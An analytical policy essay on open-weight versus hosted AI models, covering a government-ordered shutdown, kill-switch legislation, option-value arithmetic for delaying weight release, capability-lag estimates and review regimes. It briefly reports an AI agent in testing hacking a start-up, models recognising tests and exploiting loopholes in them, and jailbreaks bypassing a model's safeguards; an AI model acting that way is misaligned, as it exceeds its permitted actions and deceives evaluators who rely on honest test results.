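Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has the weakest claim to independence. Its *Sakana Fugu* advertises frontier ability "without the risk of export controls", but Fugu is a hosted model that Sakana AI can shut down. It passes each task to other companies' models and combines their answers. Pokee AI's *Sakana AI Ships Fugu* lists those models as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. All three are American and hosted, so Commerce could restrict each with the same kind of letter. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* explains that Fugu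 can switch to other models if one disappears. This helps against an order aimed at one company, like the one in June, but less against a rule for the whole American industry.

Commentators outside the United States drew a similar lesson. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) used the shutdown to argue that India needs AI under its own control. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

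Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate but denies that it was a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. That is probably right, since American users lost the models too. But a hospital in Lisbon still needs to know whether its model will stay available, and an outage lasts just as long whether or not Washington meant it to affect Europe.

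### SB 1047 and the copies a developer does not control

In 2024, California's legislature had to decide what a shutdown duty could mean for published weights. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown".

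Critics feared that the early wording would make developers responsible for switching off copies on other people's machines. No company that publishes weights could promise that, so the clause would have effectively banned publishing the largest models. Wiener narrowed the clause so that a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, and stopping the model and its derivatives where they were "controlled by a developer". Under this final text, Meta would have needed a way to shut down its own service for a future Llama model, but would have had no duty to shut down copies run by others.

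This change was sensible, since a law can't usefully demand the impossible, but it made the clause least effective for the models that are hardest to withdraw. A developer could have satisfied it for a published model by closing its own website, while everyone else kept using the model.

Another part of the bill would have required firms that rent out large amounts of computing power to be able to shut down whatever a customer was training or running on it, which could have included some of those copies. But this would have applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a downloaded model takes far less.

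For published weights, the bill relied mainly on what the developer did before release. It forbade making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. Because this duty applied before release, a developer could not escape it by arguing that the copies were no longer under its control.

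Under SB 1047, the developer would have controlled the kill switch, and California's attorney general would have had to go to court to make the developer use it. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* is therefore a little misleading when it calls the bill the most direct attempt to legislate kill switches that a government could access. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting chiefly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and took too little account of how people would use them.

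The idea returned in Congress in July 2026, when Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after an OpenAI agent in testing hacked a start-up, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. Such a switch could work quickly on a model in OpenAI's data centres. For published weights, Lieu and Moran would face the same choice as Wiener, between a duty that covers only the developer's own copies and a duty to shut down every copy, which nobody could meet.

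### Three views of what publication does to control

The table sets out who can do what once a model is in use.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Can monitor, correct, restrict or shut down the model for every user | Can do these things only on its own service; can offer a new version and ask sites to delist the old one |
| **State** | Can act on every user at once through the developer, if it has power over the developer | Has to find and give orders to hosts, download sites, businesses and individuals separately |
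| **User** | Can complain, sue or leave, but cannot keep a model that the developer withdraws | Can keep, repair, alter or delete a copy, given suitable hardware, but cannot affect anyone else's |

Some people conclude that publication destroys public control. They are right that no letter could do to GLM-5.2 what Lutnick's did to Fable 5.

Yet the control lost when weights are published belongs mostly to the developer's home country. The American government could switch off Fable 5 in Brazil. Brazil could have banned the model at home, but could not have kept it running there against the American government's wishes. When an American developer publishes weights, the American government loses a power that most governments never had, and public bodies elsewhere gain power over the copies they run. Rio's voters can vote out a city government that misuses its model, but they could not vote out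 Lutnick. This is also a form of public control, though it covers only the copies on the city's own computers.

A second view is that publication protects users from arbitrary control. The June order is good evidence for this. The government acted on a Friday evening, without published criteria, against a company it was already facing in court over a separate Pentagon dispute. R Street warns that any future administration can now use the same tool against any developer it finds inconvenient. Companies can also act arbitrarily, and a user who has a copy of the model is safe from both them and the government.

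A copy of a model's weights protects its holder against every order to withdraw the model, including a justified one, and nobody knows how to publish weights so that holders can ignore only the unreasonable orders. Suppose that Amazon had found a universal jailbreak and that criminals were using it to attack hospitals. The Commerce Department would have had an excellent reason to send Anthropic an order, but customers with their own copies could still have ignored it. So could the criminals, who would have had copies too.

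Open weights also protect fewer users than it seems, because few have the hardware to run the largest models. Someone who rents access to GLM-5.2 from an American host can lose it if the host receives a letter telling it to stop offering the model, though finding another host is much easier than finding a substitute for Anthropic.

Law could protect users from arbitrary orders while still allowing justified ones. A statute could require officials to publish their criteria, show their evidence to a judge and notify customers. This would be the better answer if governments could be trusted to follow the statute and courts ruled within days. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit was a week old when the order ended and had not yet helped customers who needed Fable 5 in June. Users in other countries have even less reason to rely on American procedure.

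The third view is that publishing a model's weights lets anyone with a copy correct it, but gives nobody power over other people's copies. As a description, this is the most accurate of the three. When Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, every user got it, including programmers who found that it blocked harmless work. If users had held the weights, each could have decided whether the extra protection was worth the blocked work. A bank might have installed the classifier, while a security team or someone planning an attack would probably have left it out.

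Whether this arrangement is good depends on who the fault harms. A clinic can repair its own copy, but when one person's copy harms somebody else, the victim most needs it corrected and cannot correct it. The victim can sue or call the police, if anyone can find out whose copy it was.

### Control moves to the release decision

Nobody can withdraw a model for everyone once its weights are published, so people who disagree about control have to settle the disagreement before publication. With a hosted model, they can put it off until after release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to one official who spoke to Axios. They had another chance three days later and took it. If Anthropic had been about to publish the weights, the request for a pause would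 have been their last chance.

The government has since moved towards intervening earlier, even with hosted models. Mayer Brown reports that on the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, another developer, at the government's request, released its newest models first to a small group of partners. Graylin and Rosenwasser identify the release as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Kessler told the House committee that developers who ignore the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

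Those tools give a company on bad terms with the Commerce Department a small, unintended incentive to publish its model's weights. A developer that hosts its model can receive a letter like Anthropic's at any time, whereas published weights fall outside the export regulations. Few companies would give away a model as valuable as Fable 5 for that reason, but a rule meant to limit the spread of dangerous abilities should not favor the developers who spread them most widely.

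Anthropic has chosen not to publish its best models, and it was the only major lab that didn't sign the July letter against broad restrictions on open models. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had made the same case as the letter when Washington pulled Fable 5. The two positions can be reconciled, because Anthropic wants governments to have a fair way of blocking unsafe models, and a government can block a hosted model before or after launch but an open-weight model only before. Two days before the Fable 5 order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic also sells hosted access, so its commercial interests agree with its principles.

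Earlier review would not have prevented the June dispute. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, the American and British governments had both examined Fable 5 before its launch, and Washington still changed its mind within three days. Because Anthropic hosted the model, the American government could impose controls and later lift them. If the weights had been published, the controls would have come too late, whether or not they were justified.

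## How much irreversibility should count in a release decision

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model if it later discovers a problem. That loss is real, but it can't alone settle whether to release the weights, because many irreversible choices are good ones. In the 1970s, economists studying wilderness worked out how to value such a loss.

### The value of keeping a choice open

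Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. It knows roughly what the water is worth, but it doesn't know whether some plant in the valley will turn out to be useful in medicine. If it waits, it can still build the dam in ten years, but if it builds now, it can't get the plant back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a government that ignores this difference will be too ready to build. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

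Leaving the valley alone gives the government option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until it knows more. Economists call this form quasi-option value, and the OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is a chance to learn something, since otherwise a delay just postpones the benefits.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist who had confused option value with the net benefit of waiting. Option value is never negative, because extra information can't make a well-judged decision worse, but the net benefit of waiting can be, because the government goes without the water while it waits. Fisher and Hanemann also repeated Arrow and Fisher's warning that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

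### A worked example

Suppose a model has a probability p = 0.05 of being dangerous. In each period after its release, it brings a benefit of B = 1 if it is safe and does net harm of L = 5 if it is dangerous. It matters for T = 20 periods, and after the first one everybody learns whether it is dangerous. These numbers are invented, so only the comparison between the results is meaningful.

| Choice | Formula | Expected value |
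|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | T[(1 − p)B − pL] | 14 |
| Wait one period, then publish only if the model is safe | (1 − p)B(T − 1) | 18.05 |
| Release now, with the power to withdraw | (1 − p)BT − pL | 18.75 |

A developer that publishes now gets the average result, 0.7, in all 20 periods because it can't act on what it learns. One that waits loses one period of benefits but avoids all the harm. One that hosts the model gets all the benefits and, if the model is dangerous, does harm for one period before withdrawing it.

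The power to withdraw is therefore worth 4.75, the difference between 18.75 and 14. This equals the harm a dangerous model would do in the 19 periods after people found out it was dangerous, multiplied by the 5% chance that the model is dangerous.

The option value of waiting, calculated by Fisher and Hanemann's method, is also 4.75. A developer that waited and learned nothing would publish the same model a period late, which is worth 13.3, and the information adds 4.75 to that. Waiting also loses the first period's value of 0.7, so the net gain is 4.05, which is the most the developer should pay for the tests that reveal the truth.

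A developer that can wait loses much less by giving up the power to withdraw, only 0.7, because waiting already prevents the harm. The power is worth most to a developer that can't find out whether its model is dangerous without releasing it.

Immediate publication passes an ordinary cost-benefit test here, since 14 is well above zero, and it would pass for any p below about 17%. But waiting is better than publishing now whenever p is above about 1%. If p is between those two figures, a developer would be wrong to publish today even though publishing would do more good than harm.

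The example also treats a 5% chance of a harm of 5 as almost equivalent to a one-in-2,000 chance of a harm of 500. Many people would want more caution in the second case, especially if the harm would fall on people who had no say.

It also assumes that benefits and harms last equally long. Most users move on to newer models, but some people keep old ones for harmful purposes. If the benefits ended after eight periods and the harm continued for all 20, publishing now would be worth 2.6 and waiting would be worth 6.65. The harm might instead fade first as people learned to defend themselves, in which case waiting would gain less.

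### Whether waiting teaches anything

The weakest assumption is that a developer learns the truth after one period. In practice, it may run its tests, wait, and know little more than before.

The tests don't have to be very good, though. In the example, waiting is worthwhile as long as they catch more than about 15% of dangerous models. But even if they caught every dangerous model, waiting would not be worthwhile if they also flagged more than about 22% of safe models as dangerous, because users would lose too many good models.

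Real tests are hard to compare with these thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Advice to "wait for more evidence" can have opposite effects, because releases usually continue while a government waits, whereas a developer that waits holds its release back.

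Fisher and Hanemann distinguish what people can learn without developing a site from what they can learn only by developing it. Botanists can study a valley's plants without flooding the valley, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. The case for acting is stronger when people can learn only by acting.

A developer can learn much of what it wants to know about a model before releasing the weights, by attacking its own model or by hosting it for a while and watching how people use it. But these methods can't show how many criminals would bother to download the weights, or whether defenders would put them to use faster than attackers. Somebody has to release weights to find that out.

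A developer can learn from publishing a smaller model first, or from watching what happens when another company publishes a similar one. It can't learn much from publishing 5% of a model, whereas an oil company can start with one exploratory well.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose weights the company held back for two weeks in August, gave other developers such a chance. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. GLM-5.3 came close to the American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

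More than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more attacks but no sudden jump in danger.

A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, in what people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument, but nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead. It is hard to say how much GLM-5.3 contributed to Black October, because hosted models also find flaws and defenders account for part of any rise in reported flaws.

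More specific evidence came at the end of that month. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

Two weeks was too short for anyone to publish this finding. But the researchers were testing what the model could do, and someone with hosted access could probably have run the same experiment before the weights came out. A longer wait might have revealed this danger, though it could not have shown how many criminals would exploit it.

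Waiting can also help when the developer learns nothing from it, because other people can prepare. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic sells hosted models and has an interest in the conclusion, and defenders still have to fix the flaws they find. Still, in the worked example, a one-period delay would be worthwhile if it let defenders reduce the harm by about 15%, even if nobody learned anything about the model.

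### When a rival will publish anyway

Now suppose a rival will publish an equivalent model after k periods, whatever the first developer does. From then on the benefits and harms are the same either way, so the first developer's choice affects only the first k periods. Publishing now is worth k[(1 − p)B − pL], and waiting one period is worth (1 − p)B(k − 1).

Waiting is then better than publishing now only if pLk > (1 − p)B, which with these numbers means k > 3.8. If the rival is six periods away, waiting is worth 4.75 and publishing now is worth 4.2. If the rival is three periods away, waiting is worth 1.9 and publishing now is worth 2.1.

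A period here is the time it takes to learn whether the model is dangerous, so waiting is better if the rival's release is more than 3.8 periods away. A developer whose rival is six months behind should wait if its tests take one month, but publish without waiting if they take three.

The tests also have to be better when a rival is near. To justify the delay, they have to catch about 15% of dangerous models if there is no rival, 56% if a rival is six periods away, and 93% if it is four periods away.

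This argument depends heavily on the condition "whatever the first developer does." A rival may be relying on the first developer's weights to build its own model, so publishing them would let it finish sooner. The rival may also hold back if the first developer shows convincingly that such a model is dangerous. Moonshot removed some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publishing it, so at least one open-weight developer responds to risk, if only modestly.

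In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) expects that if American companies stopped publishing weights, Chinese models would continue to spread through other countries, and some might be more dangerous than the American models they replaced. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models and use them to spread better safeguards.

Hedlin is right that American restraint would not end the supply of capable open-weight models, since most of them are already Chinese. But this supports publishing a model about as capable as those already available much more than it supports publishing one well ahead of them, because a rival's equivalent of the more advanced model is still some way off and k is large.

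### What a release adds

Only marginal risk counts, so harm that a rival would cause anyway is excluded. Zhang, following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, defines marginal risk as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. That baseline includes what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks, and what they will soon be able to do.

Suppose an existing open-weight model already makes four fifths of the harm possible. L then falls from 5 to 1, publishing now is worth 18, and waiting is worth 18.05, so there is hardly any reason to wait. But if the existing model also provides four fifths of the benefits, B shrinks in the same proportion, and waiting is again better by as large a margin, relative to the stakes, as it was at first. An advocate of release who subtracts existing harms but counts the full benefits will nearly always conclude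 that release is better, and an opponent can make the reverse mistake by subtracting only the existing benefits.

People also disagree about what to compare a model with. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Moonshot uses the best hosted models, which is a generous baseline because those models have safeguards.

A model can also add risk by being cheap. AISI tested open-weight and hosted models on hacking tasks in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, on tasks that both models solved every time. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro as with Opus 4.5, but a defender looking for flaws to fix could do the same.

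Small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten releases is 10% more dangerous than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that preceded them all. Yet each developer could correctly say that its model added little. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2024, would show the total increase but attribute to the tenth developer risks that the other nine had created.

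Nobody has a good way to measure the marginal risks and benefits of open models. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* called quantifying them "extremely difficult" and recommended that the American government monitor open models instead. It suggested watching the best closed models for early warnings, because open ones would probably match them within months or years.

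### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

For a company with one of the best hosted models, that delay is roughly k, the time until a model with the same ability can be downloaded even if the company keeps its own weights private.

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI also has a separate index for general ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first hosted model with an equal score.

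| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 days |
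| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo when its weights came out | 175 days |

Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December is higher than the figure at release only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The figure at release is more useful for estimating k because it measures how long people had to wait for weights with that score.

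The estimates depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

An average can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test based on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to NIST. If the worst attacks require the skills needed to score highly on that test, the lag relevant to a release decision may be longer than the general lag.

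It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, and it had clearly narrowed by AISI's later measurement. But Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump hosted models made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have largely matched it within about five months.

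These figures count from the day a hosted model became publicly available. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a company may have longer to decide than the table suggests.

If it takes a month to find out whether a hacking model is dangerous, AISI's estimate puts k between 4 and 7. In the worked example, that is above the threshold of 3.8, though only just at the lower end, so the developer should wait. If it takes two months, k is between 2 and 3.5, and the developer should publish. But the threshold assumes a 5% chance of danger. It falls to 1.8 if the chance is 10% and rises to 9.8 if it is 2%. People who agree about the capability gap can still disagree about whether to wait, because nobody knows p, the chance of danger.

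A developer that already publishes its weights is in a different position, because its nearest rival may be another open-weight company. About six weeks after Z.AI published GLM-5.2, Moonshot published Kimi K3, which NIST found to be better at hacking. With a rival that close, Z.AI would have gained little by waiting several months on its own, and Moonshot could have made the same argument about Z.AI.

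### Ten developers and one mistake

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem they called the unilateralist's curse. Several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do good. The action goes ahead if any one of them decides that it would, so the most optimistic person decides for all of them, even when that person is wrong and the action is harmful.

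Suppose that ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one releases its model. Even if each developer cut its chance of error to 2%, the chance of a release would still be 18%. Once one developer has published its weights, the caution of the other nine no longer helps.

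The 65% figure applies only if the developers make their mistakes independently. But they read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be right or wrong together. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a bad release would be 10%, the same as for one developer. The true figure for such a group would lie between 10% and 65%. Agreement among ten developers is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because their judgments overlap.

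Letting any one developer stop a release would create the opposite problem. If ten independent developers each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they would block 65% of safe models. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each party give weight to what the others think rather than act on its own judgement alone. If the ten developers published only when at least six of them judged a model safe, they would release about one in 7,000 dangerous models. Real developers are not independent, so they would do worse than that, but a developer that alone wants to publish should still suspect that it is wrong.

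Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows how little one company can achieve by withholding a model on its own. Anthropic kept the model from the public, and by September an open-weight model had similar abilities. Withholding it gave defenders some months, which may have been worth a lot, but Anthropic could not control whether the weights of such a model would ever become public.

Even if other developers would have avoided releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI was not necessarily wrong to release it, because the others may have been too cautious. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They accept that the model helps defenders, but judge that it also significantly increases what malicious users can do. Lambert thinks that increase is manageable.

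The argument that a rival will publish anyway makes the curse worse. If each of ten developers expects one of the others to publish within three periods, each has a reason to publish at once, and their doing so makes the expectation come true. If they could all have relied on one another to wait, k would have been 20, and waiting would have been better for everybody.

### What staying closed can cost for good

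A developer that waits to release a model's weights has so far lost only the benefits that release would have brought during the wait. Supporters of open release reply that keeping weights private can also do harm that nobody can undo.

The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as its benefits. Its example is a fishing fleet, which has few other uses once someone has paid for it. Hospitals that build their records, software and training around one company's hosted model have made a similar investment. If the company publishes the weights five years later, the hospitals may no longer have the staff or money to run the model themselves.

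The largest worry is concentrated power. If only a few companies have the best models, they can decide who uses them, on what terms and for what research, and they can spend their profits to influence the rules. A government with authority over those companies gains power over users abroad, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed. Publishing weights later might not reverse any of this, because by then the companies would have better models and customers who could not easily leave.

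Publishing weights only partly remedies the concentration of power, because power can also concentrate around an open-weight developer such as Alibaba. Hedlin particularly fears that if American companies leave the open-weight field, businesses and researchers in other countries will build on Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and that American closed models will not win them back.

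Withholding weights could also hold back research. Even AISI, which spends much of its time studying misuse, needs access to weights for some of its work on making models more transparent. A method for detecting deception in models might arrive years late because the researchers who would have invented it had no weights to study. Vetted access would help only the researchers whom developers chose.

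Withholding weights may also hurt defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous abilities, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue's argument is convincing for a company with skilled engineers. Papadatos is probably right about most hospitals, although they can also benefit when others use open-weight models to find and fix flaws in the software hospitals run.

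How much these losses matter depends on how long the weights stay private. In the worked example, waiting one period gains 4.05, so the delay would be a mistake only if it did lasting damage worth more than about four periods of benefits. A single pause of two weeks, or even three months, is unlikely to do that much damage, such as by entrenching a monopoly or ending a field of research.

Keeping the weights private forever is harder to defend. Suppose users of a hosted model get only three quarters of the benefit they would get from the weights, because some can't send it private data and others can't adapt it. Hosting for all 20 periods is then worth 14, the same as publishing immediately, before counting any harm from concentrated power. Hosting for one period and then publishing the weights if the model proves safe, a form of staged release, is worth 18.51.

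However, pauses can add up to long delays. A developer can always find one more danger to check, and it earns money from exclusive access while it checks. If every company delayed every model, people who rely on open weights would always be a generation behind, which might matter little for summarising support calls but a great deal for defending a power grid. A developer that wants others to believe its pause is temporary should therefore say in advance what would end it.

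The comparison is hardest for the most capable models. If a model were powerful enough to give one company or government lasting control over others, its holder would not want to give up that control, so the power to withdraw the model would protect nobody else. Publishing the weights might prevent such control, but it would also permanently give the same abilities to anyone with enough hardware. A developer could put both dangers into the formula, but would have to guess the probability and size of each, and small changes in those guesses would reverse the answer.

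## How release decisions are reviewed now, and what has been proposed

A developer can usually publish a model's weights without anyone else's approval. The American government tests some new models before release, but reportedly not open-weight ones. The EU requires developers of the largest models to assess and report on the risks, but it doesn't approve the models in advance. The Chinese government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it has let the major releases go ahead. Several proposals would give outsiders more say, but the proposals differ on whether open-weight models should face a stricter test than hosted ones.

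### The developer's own rules

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The developer writes the framework, decides whether a model meets it, and can rewrite it later.

Developers' practices vary a lot. OpenAI spent weeks attacking gpt-oss before publishing it, while Moonshot aims only to avoid going beyond the best hosted models. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Meta gave no public account of how its Llama 4 models measured up to its own framework when it published them in 2025. Meta had never committed to giving one in the framework.

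A developer can also hold back a finished model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

In the same essay, Amodei announced two other delays that are separate from the pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Both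 delays apply to Anthropic's internal work, so neither would stop anyone from releasing a model.

The pause shows that a company will sometimes keep a product off the market when no law requires it to. Holding a product back is expensive if, as Amodei writes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose to start the pause and can end it when it likes. It also sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the pause began, and its new shareholders may be less patient than its founders.

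Anthropic hosts the paused models, so it could withdraw any of them after release. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them, so it has a much stronger reason to pause first, though it has no greater duty to do so.

In late September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord meant to make such internal decisions more dependable. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that some audits will be external and that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. An auditor may well notice if a company ignores its own framework, but the accord is voluntary and does not include the Chinese companies behind most of the best open-weight models.

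### What NTIA recommended in 2024

The American government first studied the question in detail under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order on AI asked for a report on open weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* set out three choices for the government: restrict the publication of weights for powerful models, monitor those models and prepare to act, or accept or promote openness.

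NTIA advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time", but to keep collecting and evaluating evidence and to preserve the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

Under that option, the government could restrict the next dangerous model, but it could do little about one whose weights were released while the government was still collecting evidence. Monitoring works well if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, because the evidence from one release arrives in time for the next, but it works badly if a single model makes a large jump in capability.

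Later policy has superseded NTIA's recommendation. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged American companies to publish open models. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, continued some monitoring and has examined models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after their release. Testing before release returned in June 2026, in a form that NTIA had not proposed.

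### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and the review it creates is voluntary.

The first step is a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, consults other officials and decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Pillsbury. The order focuses mostly on hacking because its main purpose is cyber defence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins with protecting federal computer systems. A model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at biology would apparently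 fall below the threshold.

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that this comes before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the whole delay can be longer than 30 days, since public release usually follows the partner stage.

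Officials can't use the order to stop a release, because it expressly authorises no mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic shut down Fable 5. A company that hosts its models therefore has good reason to treat the voluntary review as nearly mandatory.

The details were due by 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House presented it to leading AI companies on 4 August. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished, so what outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed people who were briefed on it.

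*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing its sources, that the framework exempts open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that developers are to submit only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability. Companies and officials may disagree about what that phrase means, though models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will probably qualify. American open-weight models are exempt at first, but the government might review them later if they make a breakthrough.

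If these reports are right, the US government reviews hosted models before release but not open-weight models, for which that review matters most because they can't be withdrawn. When the government reconsidered Fable 5, it could act only because Anthropic hosted the model.

The exemption is fairly well justified while American open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, as they generally have. A test for state-of-the-art hacking would catch few of them, and review could discourage the remaining American developers of open models, whom the administration wants to help against Chinese competitors. These reasons stop applying once an American company is about to publish a model at the frontier. The provision for later review may not help then, because the developer would have had no reason to submit the model and officials might learn of the breakthrough only after its release.

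California's SB 53 sets the same reporting duties for open-weight and hosted models. The legislature passed it a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the day the model becomes available, and the largest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. California can fine a company that doesn't publish the report, but the law doesn't let the state block a model's release.

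### What the EU requires before release

The EU's AI Act has lighter rules for small open models and full duties for large ones. A developer that publishes a small model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation that other providers must provide to regulators and to businesses building on their models. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

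Many open-weight models don't qualify even for this. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence is not open enough if it requires some commercial users to get separate permission. Kimi K3's licence, with its $20 million revenue limit for hosting businesses, would probably fail for that reason alone.

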